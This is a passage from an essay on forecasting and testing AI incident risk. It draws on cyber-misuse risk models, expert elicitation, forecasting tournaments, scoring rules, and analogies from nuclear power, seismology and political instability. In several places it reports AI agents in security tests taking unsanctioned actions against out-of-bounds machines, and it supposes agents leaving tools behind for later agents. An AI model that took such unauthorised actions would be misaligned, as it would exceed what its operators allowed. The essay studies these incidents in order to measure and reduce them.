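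Only seven experts answered all the questions, and the researchers excluded the responses of two who had misread what they were asked. The rest disagreed about what Cybench measures. On the second-hardest task, the final estimates were 55–60% in one discussion group and 33% in the other. The first group thought many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot, while the second thought real attacks are messier than isolated exercises. More precise Cybench scores wouldn't settle this disagreement, but an experiment comparing attackers with and without a model would help more.

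Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the approach to nine complete attack scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four factors:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each conditional on the one before. The inputs are historical data for attacks without AI, plus expert estimates of how each factor changes as models solve harder benchmark tasks. A computer then draws thousands of random values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of yearly losses in dollars. In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of October 2025 raised the expected loss.

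Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. For the other eight, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts. On the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The model multiplies four factors, three of which are quantities. If all three were 70% too low, the result would be too low by a factor of 37. The two groups' actual estimates of the increase in total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

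The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less danger from a model that could solve harder tasks, which makes little sense if the model can still solve the easier ones. The risk models leave out any response by defenders and assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities. Murray and colleagues warn against reading the results as a forecast or basing decisions on the exact numbers. They published the results so that experts can see which factor they disagree about, and the risk models already seem useful for that purpose.

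Wisakanto and colleagues cover a much wider range of risks in less detail. Their method adapts probabilistic risk assessment, which combines fault trees, event trees and estimates of harm to work out how likely and how bad an accident would be. Assessors go through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and write scenarios in which each leads to harm. They give each scenario one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels, which run from more than 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a trillion. A table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9.

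The broad bands avoid false precision, but errors still multiply across the steps of a scenario. If assessors know each of three probabilities only to within a factor of ten, the result is uncertain by a factor of 1,000. When assessors still disagree after discussion, the method keeps the highest reasonable estimate, and the summary reports the highest risk level among the scenarios. These rules make a serious risk hard to overlook, but the result isn't a probability comparable with outcomes. If ten independent scenarios each have a 1% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is nearly 10%, but the summary reports only the highest individual risk level.

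### Choosing a reference class

Forecasters usually recommend that experts start their estimates from a base rate in similar past cases, but it is hard to decide which cases are similar. Suppose a laboratory plans fifty hacking tests of Mythos 5.1 with live internet access. One reference class is all 122 runs in the AI Security Institute's test, whose 8.2% rate suggests about four affected runs. Another is the 43 runs that used Mythos 5, the model's direct predecessor, whose 21% rate suggests about ten.

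Both classes are defensible, since the wider one has more data and the narrower one is more like the planned tests. But the new version may also have improved. Reducing the 21% in the same proportion as severely harmful actions fell in Anthropic's own simulations gives about 8%, which is close to the wider class's rate, but only by coincidence. Reporting a single base rate hides the choice between classes, so it is better to give the answer from each and explain how much weight each one gets.

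For severe incidents, the choice of reference class partly depends on what counts as AI. In *What could small scale disasters from AI look like*, a discussion of a draft forecasting question, one reply suggested the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. Its automated flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people, but the software followed fixed rules and was not trained on data.

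The class of all software failures that killed 100 people or cost a billion dollars would include those crashes and the faulty CrowdStrike update that disabled millions of computers in July 2024. If those were the only two cases in the ten years to October 2025, the rate was 0.2 a year, and the chance of another before 2032 was about 71%. Suppose instead that we count only machine-learning systems, and that none had failed that badly. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events that haven't happened yet, gives the chance of no such failure in the next m years as (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) after n years without one. With n = 10 and m = 6.2, the chance of at least one such failure is 36%.

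### Whose judgement to trust

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how SaferAI gathers estimates from experts. The experts first make estimates alone, then discuss them as a group and estimate again. Working alone first keeps the most confident speaker from setting everyone's starting point. In the cyber models, each human expert's estimates were then weighted equally.

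The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by how well they answer questions whose answers the analyst already knows. For each question, experts give a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If an expert is perfectly calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high value. A statistical test gives the probability that such an expert would miss these proportions by at least as much as the real expert did. Cooke multiplies this probability by a score for how narrow the ranges are to get the expert's weight, and usually drops experts whose calibration is too poor.

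In a made-up test with ten questions, two true answers fall outside Ana's ranges, one at each end, and six fall outside Ben's, three at each end. The other answers fall evenly above and below the middle values. Ana's calibration score is 0.83 and Ben's is 0.0018. Even if Ben's narrower ranges gave him twice Ana's information score, her weight would be about 230 times his.

This reflects Ben's calibration, since he claimed 90% confidence but was right only four times in ten. In other fields, Cooke's weights have mostly outperformed equal ones on questions not used to set the weights. Suitable questions are harder to find for AI. Analysts could ask about last quarter's incident reports or unpublished test results, but someone who predicts benchmark scores well may have no special insight into whether criminals will use the models.

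Murray and colleagues had no such answers for their cyber models, so they checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group. The correlation between disagreement and range width varied from 0.08 to 0.8, depending on the expert. This shows which experts take disagreement into account, but the whole group could still be wrong.

Forecasting tournaments are another way to find good judges. Participants answer many questions, and organisers score them once the outcomes are known. Those with the best records are often called superforecasters. Hadshar describes a 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and then discussed them in stages. A good record on elections and wars is some evidence of good judgement about AI. But most tournament questions concern events that happen fairly often, and few people have had the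 chance to show they can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% one.

### What forecasters expect

On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* covers events that cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, in 2021 dollars. On 21 October 2025, the forecast was 80%, with 141 forecasters. An earlier forecast, with 135 forecasters, had a median of 75% and a mean of 64%, so a minority gave much lower probabilities. Both predate the break-ins of 2026.

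A harder version of the question requires 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. Its forecast on Metaculus was 25% in December 2024 and 40% the following October, with about 40 forecasters. The October forecasts for the two questions, 80% and 40%, are hard to reconcile. If such events arrive independently at a steady rate, an 80% chance of at least one implies about 1.6 expected events, and a 40% chance implies about 0.5. Nearly a third of the disasters that meet the lower threshold would also meet the much higher one. This could happen if the losses are extremely heavy-tailed, but a more likely explanation is that different people answered the two questions.

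The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers answers from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. At a constant rate, those answers imply one event every 20 to 25 years, while the Metaculus forecast implies one about every four years. The Metaculus question has a far lower damage threshold, which could explain much of the gap. Figures such as 80% or 62% are therefore hard to interpret without the threshold and the deadline.

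Estimates of larger disasters vary more. Samotsvety (2024), a group of experienced forecasters, asked six members for the probability of an AI catastrophe that might be a precursor of existential risk. Their answers were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The group's combined figure was 9.7%, which matches the geometric mean of the odds, while a simple average gives 17%. One forecaster reported wavering between 0.2% and 20%.

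Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts assessed 24 risks. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85% if those 18 risks were independent, but could be as low as 10% if they all described the same few events. A government can't determine from the separate estimates which figure is closer to the truth.

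Few such forecasts have been tested. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) collected forecasts of an attack before 2025. The forecast shown when the question closed, on the last day of 2024, was 0.4%, and no such attack occurred. The forecast was correct, but it is weak evidence of skill because almost no time was left for an attack.

Forecasts of incidents also depend on how fast AI improves. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some experts believe AI will improve its own development so much that its capabilities grow explosively. An expert who expects weaker models may expect fewer incidents, although stronger models could make fewer mistakes.

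Conditional questions separate the pace of AI progress from the risk of a disaster. A forecaster first says how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress are, and then how likely a disaster is in each case. With invented probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20% for the three scenarios, and disaster risks of 40%, 60% and 90%, the overall risk is 60%:

0.3 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.60

The scenarios must cover every possibility. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's*, a critique of one of the institute's surveys, objects that respondents had to choose between three scenarios with no "none of these" option. Respondents could not assign any probability to an outcome slower than the slow scenario. Conditional answers also don't show whether the condition causes the outcome. Forecasters might expect more disasters in a world with strict AI laws only because disasters prompt governments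 to pass such laws.

### The record in nuclear power

Nuclear power is the best field for testing these methods because its engineers have used them for half a century. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its *Reactor Safety Study*, led by Norman Rasmussen. His team drew fault and event trees for two American plants and estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

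The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so at the predicted rate we would expect about one core melt. There have been five: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, or five times the predicted rate. Including partial melts in early designs, such as the Fermi reactor, would make the gap larger.

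If one core melt is expected, the Poisson probability of five or more is 0.4%. But this assumes the melts were independent, and the three at Fukushima weren't. A single tsunami flooded the backup power supplies, a shared cause like the logging outage in the example. Counting Fukushima as one accident reduces the total from five to three, and the probability of three or more is 8%. That still casts some doubt on the estimate but doesn't refute it.

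Defenders of risk assessment reply that Rasmussen's team never studied Soviet reactors. American power reactors have run for about 5,000 reactor-years with one core melt, at Three Mile Island. At the rate in the 1975 study, the expected number of melts over that period is 0.25 and the chance of at least one is 22%, so the American record is compatible with the study. Defenders add that operators and regulators made changes after each accident, so the historical frequency probably overstates today's risk.

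Critics don't think these replies are enough. The physicist Suvrat Raju argued in 2016 that the worldwide accident record contradicts the industry's estimates, even after reasonable allowances for differences in safety between countries and periods. In 1978, official reviewers of the *Reactor Safety Study* couldn't say whether its probabilities were too high or too low, but they concluded that it had greatly understated the uncertainty.

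Defenders' best argument for these models is that they are more useful for finding weak points than for predicting total risk. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and operator mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that had preoccupied regulators. Four years later, a stuck valve let coolant escape at Three Mile Island, and the operators made the leak worse by cutting back the emergency cooling. AI risk models have no comparable success yet. In SaferAI's cyber models, the factor that adds the most risk varies by scenario, and for eight of the nine scenarios the ranking of factors is based on a language model's estimates.

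## How can a forecast that names no system and no date be tested?

A tester can compare the forecaster's probabilities with what happened across many cases. The test is fair only if the scoring rule and a rival forecast were chosen beforehand. Most kinds of AI incident are far more common than reactor core melts, so a year or two of data can be enough to test a forecast of their rate. Reactors had to run for decades before anyone could compare the 1975 estimate of core melts with the record.

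### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, and here a higher number is better. Some rules encourage exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance that a company's agents will cause an incident next month, and her score is whatever probability she gave to the actual outcome. If she says 70%, she expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points. If she says 100%, she expects 0.70, so she can raise her expected score by overstating her confidence.

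Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster expects the most points when she states what she believes. One such rule, the logarithmic score or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome. If she believes an incident has a 70% chance, she expects to score −0.61 on average by saying 70%, −0.76 by saying 90% and −1.39 by saying 99%. If she says 100% and no incident occurs, her score is minus infinity. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018), which deals with epidemics, warns that the log score is very sensitive to outcomes the forecaster considered nearly impossible. This sensitivity seems mostly right for AI incidents, since someone who rules out a disaster should lose badly when it happens, but it also means that one surprise can outweigh years of good forecasts.

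*Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (2022) describes the widely accepted principle that forecasts should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. Sharp forecasts give probabilities near 0 or 1, or narrow ranges. Suppose 10 of 100 deployments have an incident. Ana gives every deployment a 10% chance. Ben gives 40% to each of the 20 deployments with live internet access, eight of which have an incident, and 2.5% to each of the other 80, two of which do. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Ben's log scores add up to −22.8, which is better than Ana's −32.5. The gap of 9.7 log units measures how much Ben gained by knowing which deployments had access.

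Sharpness is useful only if the forecasts are calibrated, according to *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022). If Ben had assigned those 20 deployments a probability of 90% instead of 40%, his total would have been −37.8, worse than Ana's.

A forecast of a yearly count needs a probability for every possible count. If the forecaster uses a Poisson distribution with an expected count of λ, the log score when k incidents occur is the logarithm of the Poisson formula:

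k ln λ − λ − ln k!

If she really expects m incidents, her average score depends on λ only through m ln λ − λ, which is highest at λ = m, so this score is proper too. The last term is the same for every Poisson forecast, so it cancels when a tester compares two of them. According to *Cross Validation for the log Gaussian Cox Process* (2026), the log score is, under mild conditions, the only strictly proper rule that depends only on the probability of what actually happened. *Validation of point process predictions with proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends it whenever all the rival models are Poisson, because tests that use it tend to detect real differences better.

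Forecasters often report average errors instead, as the hackathon team did for its forecasts of the AI Incident Database. *Analyzing count data using a time series model* (2020) repeats a warning that absolute and percentage errors are not appropriate for counts. If incidents follow a Poisson model and average one every two months, 61% of months have none. Forecasting no incidents every month then gives the smallest average absolute error, but that forecast would be useless to a regulator. Percentage errors are undefined for months with no incidents.

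### Which baseline should a forecast beat?

The hackathon team's median forecast for 2025 was 302 recorded incidents, and Stanford HAI counts 362. The quality of that forecast depends on how it compares with simpler ones. Repeating the 2024 count would have given 233, and assuming the same percentage growth as in 2024, when the count rose from 149 to 233, would have given about 364.

| Forecast for 2025 | Expected count | Log score for 362 |
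|---|---|---|
| Same as last year | 233 | −34.4 |
| Hackathon team's median | 302 | −9.5 |
| Same growth as last year | 364 | −3.9 |

The team's forecast scored about 25 log units better than "same as last year", which means it gave the actual count a probability 65 billion times as high. It scored about 6 log units worse than "same growth as last year", which gave the actual count a probability about 270 times as high as the team's forecast did.

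These baselines were chosen after the count was known, so someone could have picked whichever one made the team look good or bad. The comparison shows only that the verdict depends on the choice of baseline. Even the growth rule's win is fragile, because it combines 149 from the team's data with 233 from Stanford HAI's. With the team's own figure of 215 for 2024, the rule gives 310, and the comparable total for 2025 is about 334. Its lead then shrinks to less than one log unit, practically a tie.

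The table also treats every forecast as Poisson, and the data look nothing like that. At an expected count of 302 the Poisson standard deviation is 17.4, so 362 is about 3.5 standard deviations too high. If the Poisson forecast were right, a count of 362 or more would turn up about once in 2,300 years. A more sensible reading is that reporting and AI use vary from year to year, which calls for a wider, overdispersed forecast. (The team did allow for extra scatter in its intervals, so the table scores only its median.)

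If the forecaster had kept 302 but used a negative binomial distribution (a Poisson distribution whose rate itself varies) with about twice the standard deviation, her log score would have been −5.9 instead of −9.5. If the count had come out at exactly 302, the extra width would have lowered her score by only 0.7. A wider interval therefore reduces the penalty for a large miss and loses little when the forecast is right. However, she has to get the width from earlier years, not from the miss she is trying to excuse.

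### Testing the condition itself

An accurate forecast of the yearly number of incidents could still be wrong about what makes them likely. Testing a condition requires comparing the incident rate when the condition is present with the rate when it is absent.

Suppose a forecaster claims that live internet access doubles the rate of unauthorised actions, and the company has equal numbers of runs with and without access. If the claim is true, two thirds of the incidents should come from runs with access. If access makes no difference, half should. The number of incidents needed to tell these apart is approximately

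n = [(1.96 × √(½ × ½) + 0.84 × √(⅔ × ⅓)) / (⅔ − ½)]² ≈ 69

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of declaring a difference, in either direction, when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a doubled rate if there is one. If access doubles the rate, the company would expect 46 of 69 incidents to come from runs with access and 23 from runs without. It would declare a difference if 43 or more came from runs with access. Detecting a tripled rate takes about 29 incidents, and detecting a 50% increase takes about 194.

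The rarer the incidents, the longer it takes to collect 69 of them. The UK AI Security Institute's agents took unsanctioned action in 8.2% of runs, all of which had live internet access. If the rate without access were half that, a comparison would take about 560 runs of each kind. If the rates were 2 in 10,000 with access and 1 in 10,000 without, it would take 230,000 of each. The calculation assumes that incidents are independent. If they arrive in bunches because an agent leaves tools behind for later agents, the company should count bunches instead of individual incidents.

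Incomplete reporting does little harm if a company records the same share of incidents with and without the condition. If it records a fifth of them, the test needs about 345 actual incidents instead of 69, but the ratio between the two rates is still correct. The ratio is biased when the condition affects reporting. Outsiders complain when an agent with internet access breaks into their server, but they don't hear about an agent that misbehaves offline. If the company records 40% of incidents with access and 20% without, its records will show twice the rate with access even if access makes no difference.

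Confounding can produce the same false result even when the records are perfect. Suppose incidents occur in 4% of hard tasks and 1% of easy ones, whether or not the agent has access. If the company gives access mainly for hard tasks, 1,000 runs with access might include 800 hard tasks, while 1,000 runs without it might include 200. That would give 34 incidents with access and 16 without, again about double. Comparing hard tasks only with other hard tasks would remove the effect, if someone recorded how hard each task was.

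A staggered rollout avoids much of this problem. A company that plans to give every customer's agents internet access over six months can randomize the order, then compare customers who have access with those still waiting in the same month. A new model released in March, or a burst of press attention, affects both groups. However, the waiting group shrinks as the rollout proceeds. Once 90% of the activity has access, detecting a doubled rate takes about 270 incidents, so most of the evidence comes from the middle months. Many companies switch a feature on for everyone on the same day, so they cannot make this comparison.

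Randomised tests give even cleaner evidence, because the tester chooses at random which runs get access and logs every run. But the results are about test tasks, and users may give agents quite different tasks.

Counting near misses speeds up either design. If there are nine near misses for every harmful incident, the combined count reaches 69 ten times sooner. But a condition may not raise both rates equally. For example, a monitor might catch nearly all bad actions offline but miss half of them online. Internet access would then raise the rate of harm by much more than the rate of near misses. I would count both and report them separately.

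### When the condition never comes about

"If regulators ban live internet access in agent tests, unauthorised actions will fall by half" is a conditional forecast. If no regulator imposes the ban, the forecast is neither right nor wrong. Forecasting sites usually cancel questions whose condition is not met. The three scenarios for 2030 from Cebrian and colleagues have the same problem, since regulation can follow at most one of the three paths and the projections for the other two can never be checked against data.

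Scoring a conditional forecast only when its condition holds is still proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, as long as the forecast doesn't affect whether the condition holds. In policy, forecasts often do affect this. Suppose a forecaster predicts disaster under a light-touch law, and legislators believe her and pass a strict one instead. Nobody can then score her prediction, and she can keep making similar ones without mistakes lowering her score. One remedy is to leave a small share of decisions to chance. A developer could grant AI agents access at random in 5% of the cases where staff would otherwise have refused it, at least for low-stakes tasks. Otherwise, the forecast is tested only on agents that staff already trusted.

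An easier remedy is to choose conditions that already hold in some places and not in others. Nobody can test a claim about a worldwide ban this year, but a forecaster can compare companies that test their agents offline with companies that don't. She should also publish how many of her conditional forecasts lapsed. If she made twenty and only two could be tested, her track record consists of those two.

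### Earthquakes in California

Seismologists have probably gone furthest in testing this kind of forecast. *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models I* (Zechar, Schorlemmer and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which modellers submitted 17 forecasts for California starting on 1 January 2006. Each forecast gave the expected number of earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more over five years in small map cells (7,682 for the whole region). Modellers did not have to name a day or a fault. The organisers specified the data source, data processing and proposed evaluation metrics in advance. *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) argues that testing on future data in this way effectively eliminates worries about overfitting, where a model fits the quirks of past data and then fails on new data.

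Two of the tests are simple enough to borrow. The number test checks whether the total number of earthquakes falls inside the forecast's 95% range. The likelihood test adds up the Poisson log scores over all the cells. Testers then simulate many earthquake records from the forecast, as *Residual analysis methods for space--time point processes* (2012) describes, and score those too. If the real record scores lower than nearly all the simulated ones, the earthquakes struck where they were unlikely under the forecast.

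*Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) explains a flaw in the likelihood test. The more earthquakes a model predicts, the lower its expected score, so a model that predicts far too many can pass trivially. Simulating only records with the same number of earthquakes as actually occurred fixes this, because it tests where the model predicts earthquakes separately from how many it predicts.

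The region had 31 target earthquakes in the five years, and the best model, by Helmstetter and colleagues, smoothed the locations of past earthquakes, including small ones. Other modellers then combined it with rival models to make 16 hybrids, which they fitted to data from 2006–2010. Five of the hybrids did significantly better than the original on those same years. *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California* (Bayona, Savran and colleagues, 2022) tested the hybrids on the 40 earthquakes of the following decade and found that none was significantly better than the original. This result is the best argument I know of for distrusting an AI incident model that has been tested only on incidents that happened before it was built.

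All 22 forecasts in that test failed the Poisson number test, because the decade was unusually quiet. The hybrids for southern California predicted about 44 earthquakes, but the two regions they covered had 13 and 16. Sixteen is more than four Poisson standard deviations below 44. Bayona and colleagues also tried a wider negative binomial range, with the spread taken from past decades, and 16 is still more than two of its standard deviations too low. Even the Helmstetter model, which no other model beat, failed the tests of where earthquakes would strike, so data can show that even the best available forecast is wrong.

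Clusters of earthquakes also distorted the scores. Three earthquakes struck one cell near Hawthorne, Nevada, on a single day in 2016, which lowered the Helmstetter model's score by about 20 log units. When Bayona and colleagues scored only whether a cell had any earthquake, the drop was about 6. Out of 7,682 cells, six with more than one earthquake accounted for 39% of the model's total score for locations. A tester of AI forecasts could likewise score whether each company had any incident in a given month, so that several incidents from one bad update don't dominate the score.

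AI incidents, like earthquakes, tend to cluster, and it is hard to predict when they will happen. But seismometers record every earthquake of this size, whether or not journalists report it, and earthquake magnitude has an agreed scale. California's faults also barely change in ten years, so seismologists can wait a decade for 40 events, while someone forecasting agent failures can't wait that long.

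### Software vulnerabilities

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) forecasts each year how many software vulnerabilities will enter the public CVE catalogue. This is much closer to counting AI incidents, because people have to find, report and assign a number to every entry.

For 2025, FIRST (2025) forecast 45,505 vulnerabilities, with a range of 41,000 to 50,000. Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026) gives the actual total as 49,972, just 28 below the top of the range. Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) gives 48,185. The forecast was 9% or 6% too low, depending on which count is used. Using the 2024 total of roughly 40,000 as the forecast would have missed by two to three times as much.

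At this scale, nearly all the uncertainty was about the rate rather than Poisson scatter around it. The Poisson standard deviation for an expected count of 45,505 is 213, and the outcome was at least 12 standard deviations away. FIRST had sensibly given a range far wider than Poisson scatter alone would imply.

Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) reports that FIRST's median forecast for 2026 is 59,427 CVEs, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673. The total could more than double or fall by 40% and still land inside that interval. Landing inside would be weak evidence of skill, since hardly any plausible total would fall outside. The stated probabilities also need to be reconciled. FIRST's Éireann Leverett told Computer Weekly that there was a 10% chance of exceeding 118,000, but a 90% interval with equal tails leaves only a 5% chance of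 a total above its upper bound.

By May it was already unclear which number counted as the forecast, so the same data could make it look badly wrong or nearly perfect. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, found 20,293 new entries from January to April, 46% more than expected under a February forecast of 43,757 for the whole year. The published median, however, was 59,427. At the pace of those four months, the year would end at about 60,900, close to that median.

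Gamblin traces most of the excess to two organisations that began recording more. GitHub's entries rose from 785 in the first four months of 2025 to 4,313 in the same months a year later, partly because it was numbering old advisories, and VulnCheck's rose from 26 to 837. He doesn't think software suddenly became less secure. He also projects that fewer than 1% of the new entries from these two sources will call for immediate action. A forecast limited to the serious vulnerabilities would be more useful to defenders and less likely to be skewed by a backlog of old advisories. AI incident forecasters could likewise forecast deaths or break-ins separately from the total.

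As with CVEs, a few people's decisions about what to record can move the AI Incident Database's count. The problem is smaller for CVEs, because more than 400 organisations assign CVE numbers for their own products and the yearly total is over a hundred times larger. Neither field has a good measure of exposure.

### Political instability

The Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group, forecasts which countries are at risk of civil war, the collapse of democracy or similar crises. Its model is almost a pure tendency forecast, because it lists conditions that make a crisis likely but doesn't predict which of the countries that meet them will have one.

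In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010) matched each of 117 crises with three stable countries from the same region and year, and compared conditions two years before the crisis began. Four variables mainly distinguished the countries headed for crisis from the stable ones: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring states, and state discrimination against a minority. The matching controls for confounding by region and year, since a crisis in Africa in 1969 is compared only with stable African countries of that time.

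They then asked how well an analyst using this model would have predicted events from 1995 to 2004. For each year, they ranked all eligible countries by risk, using data from two years earlier.

| Countries by forecast risk, 1995–2004 | Crisis began | Stayed stable | Yearly crisis rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | 18 | 233 | 7.2% |
| The rest | 3 | 992 | 0.3% |

About 93% of the warnings were not followed by a crisis, yet crises were 24 times as common in the top fifth as elsewhere. The forecast is therefore poor at predicting a crisis in any one country but excellent at identifying where crises concentrate.

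Whether the model beats a simple baseline depends on the score used. If we read each warning as a prediction of a crisis, the model was right in 81% of cases, while someone who always said "no crisis" would have been right in 98%. The log score reverses that ranking. A forecaster who gave 7.2% to the top fifth and 0.3% to the rest would have beaten one who gave every case the average rate by about 21 log units, although this slightly overstates the model's advantage because those rates were calculated from the outcomes. The percentage of correct answers is close to worthless for rare events, and anyone who quotes it for AI incidents should also give the percentage for always predicting "no incident".

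The test was flawed because Goldstone and colleagues had chosen the four variables using data up to 2003, even though they estimated each year's weights only from earlier data. In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found that the model predicted best in exactly the years of that test and has done relatively poorly since. They rule out the Arab uprisings as the whole explanation and conclude that the causes of instability change over time.

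Like the events political scientists forecast, AI incidents are rare in most settings and depend on people who react to what happens. Political scientists have a complete list of countries, including those where nothing happened, but nobody has such a list of AI deployments. However, a developer can randomly choose which agents get internet access, while no researcher can randomly assign regimes to countries.

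### A specimen forecast

Here is how a forecaster might write down the claim about internet access before 2027 begins. The institute and the numbers are hypothetical.

| Part | What the forecaster writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | Internet access doubles the share of runs with an unsanctioned action |
| Population and period | All cybersecurity test runs of released models at one testing institute in 2027 |
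| Event | The agent tries to enter, alter or send code to a machine that its written instructions put out of bounds, whether or not it succeeds |
| Condition | For each model and task, a random half of the runs gets an isolated imitation of the internet. The other half gets only the test network, which also contains machines that are out of bounds |
| Data source | Complete logs of every run, which two reviewers who haven't seen the forecast classify separately |
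| Exposure | 600 runs with access and 600 without |
| Baseline | Access makes no difference |
| Scoring rule | Log score for how the affected runs divide between the two halves |
| Probability | 75% that the claim outscores the baseline |

The network is an imitation, so these events only simulate incidents and harm no one. The institute counts each affected run once, no matter how many things the agent tried, and wipes the environment after every run so that agents can't leave anything for one another.

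If 8% of runs with access and 4% of runs without it are affected, there will be 48 and 24 affected runs. The total of 72 is just above the 69 that the comparison needs. Under the claim, each affected run has a two-thirds chance of coming from the half with access, compared with one half under the baseline. Each affected run with access therefore raises the claim's log score relative to the baseline by ln(⅔ ÷ ½) = 0.29, and each one without access lowers it by 0.41. The claim ends up about 4 log units ahead if the split is 48 to 24, and about 4 behind if it is 36 to 36.

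With 72 affected runs, the claim beats the baseline only if at least 43 of them come from the half with access. A result of 42 or fewer counts against the claim. If the number is 40 or fewer, the forecaster also withdraws the claim that access doubles the rate, because a true doubling would produce a number that low only about 3% of the time. If the total falls far short of 69, the institute reports the score but calls the test inconclusive. If the institute never runs the comparison, the forecaster lists the claim as untested.

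## What does it mean to say that a condition tends to cause incidents?

An experiment can show that internet access doubled the rate of unsanctioned actions at one institute in one year. Regulators and developers usually want to know something more general, such as whether this is true:

*Other things being equal, giving an agent wider permissions raises the rate of unauthorised actions.*

Permissions are the actions the computer system allows the agent to take, such as reading a folder or deleting a customer's record. An action is unauthorised if the agent's instructions rule it out, even if the system allows it. If a company loosened the instructions along with the permissions, fewer actions would count as unauthorised, and the rate could fall even if the agent did exactly the same things.

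It's hard to say what would show the claim to be false, because even if it is true, some companies will widen permissions and see no rise in incidents. Philosophers call this a ceteris paribus claim, from the Latin for "other things being equal". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011), philosophers have argued intensely since the 1980s about whether such claims have any testable content.

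### Mill's tendencies

John Stuart Mill dealt with the same problem in an 1836 essay, later collected in *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy*. Economists reasoned as if people wanted only wealth, and their predictions often failed. Mill thought they usually went wrong by predicting a result when the evidence supported only a tendency, "a power acting with a certain intensity in that direction". For example, balloons rise, so it is false that all heavy bodies fall. But all heavy bodies, including balloons, tend to fall, because gravity pulls on them even when the air holds them up.

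Mill called influences like the air "disturbing causes". He compared them to friction, which engineers at first allowed for by guesswork and later learned to calculate. In his view, a disturbing cause also acts in cases that people don't call exceptions. For example, the air that holds up a balloon also slows a falling stone.

When a condition that tends to cause incidents doesn't lead to more of them, we can test a proposed explanation by checking whether it holds in other cases. Suppose a company widens its agents' permissions, sees no rise in unauthorised actions, and credits a new rule that an employee must confirm each risky action. If the company is right, the same rule should also reduce unauthorised actions among agents with narrow permissions, and at other companies. If it doesn't, something else probably kept the rate down.

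Mill didn't want people to use disturbing causes to protect a theory from evidence. He wrote that people often notice an overlooked cause only because a prediction failed, and that a failure can show that the theory left out most of what matters. But he thought economists could hardly ever run a decisive experiment, because they would need two nations alike in everything except, say, their trade policy. He concluded that they had to work out the effect of each cause separately and add the effects up. AI developers can run the same agent on the same task thousands of times with different permissions, so they have much less excuse for relying on reasoning alone.

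### An influence without a rise

Here are the rates at a made-up company:

| Unauthorised actions per 10,000 runs | No approval step | Approval step |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | 12 | 4 |
| Wide permissions | 36 | 12 |

In January, the company's agents had narrow permissions and no approval step. In February, the company widened the permissions and added the approval step on the same day. The incident rate was 12 in both months. If the company had added the approval step and left the permissions alone, the rate would have dropped to 4. The wider permissions therefore tripled the rate, though anyone who looked only at the totals would conclude that they did nothing.

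"Tends to" can therefore mean two things. In the causal sense, wider permissions raise the rate of unauthorised actions, even if other factors lower it. In the statistical sense, agents with wider permissions do in fact take more unauthorised actions than other agents. At this company, only the causal claim is true. If every company that widened permissions also added an approval step, the statistical claim could be false across the whole industry. The statistical claim can also be true without the causal one, if developers give wide permissions mainly to agents with hard tasks.

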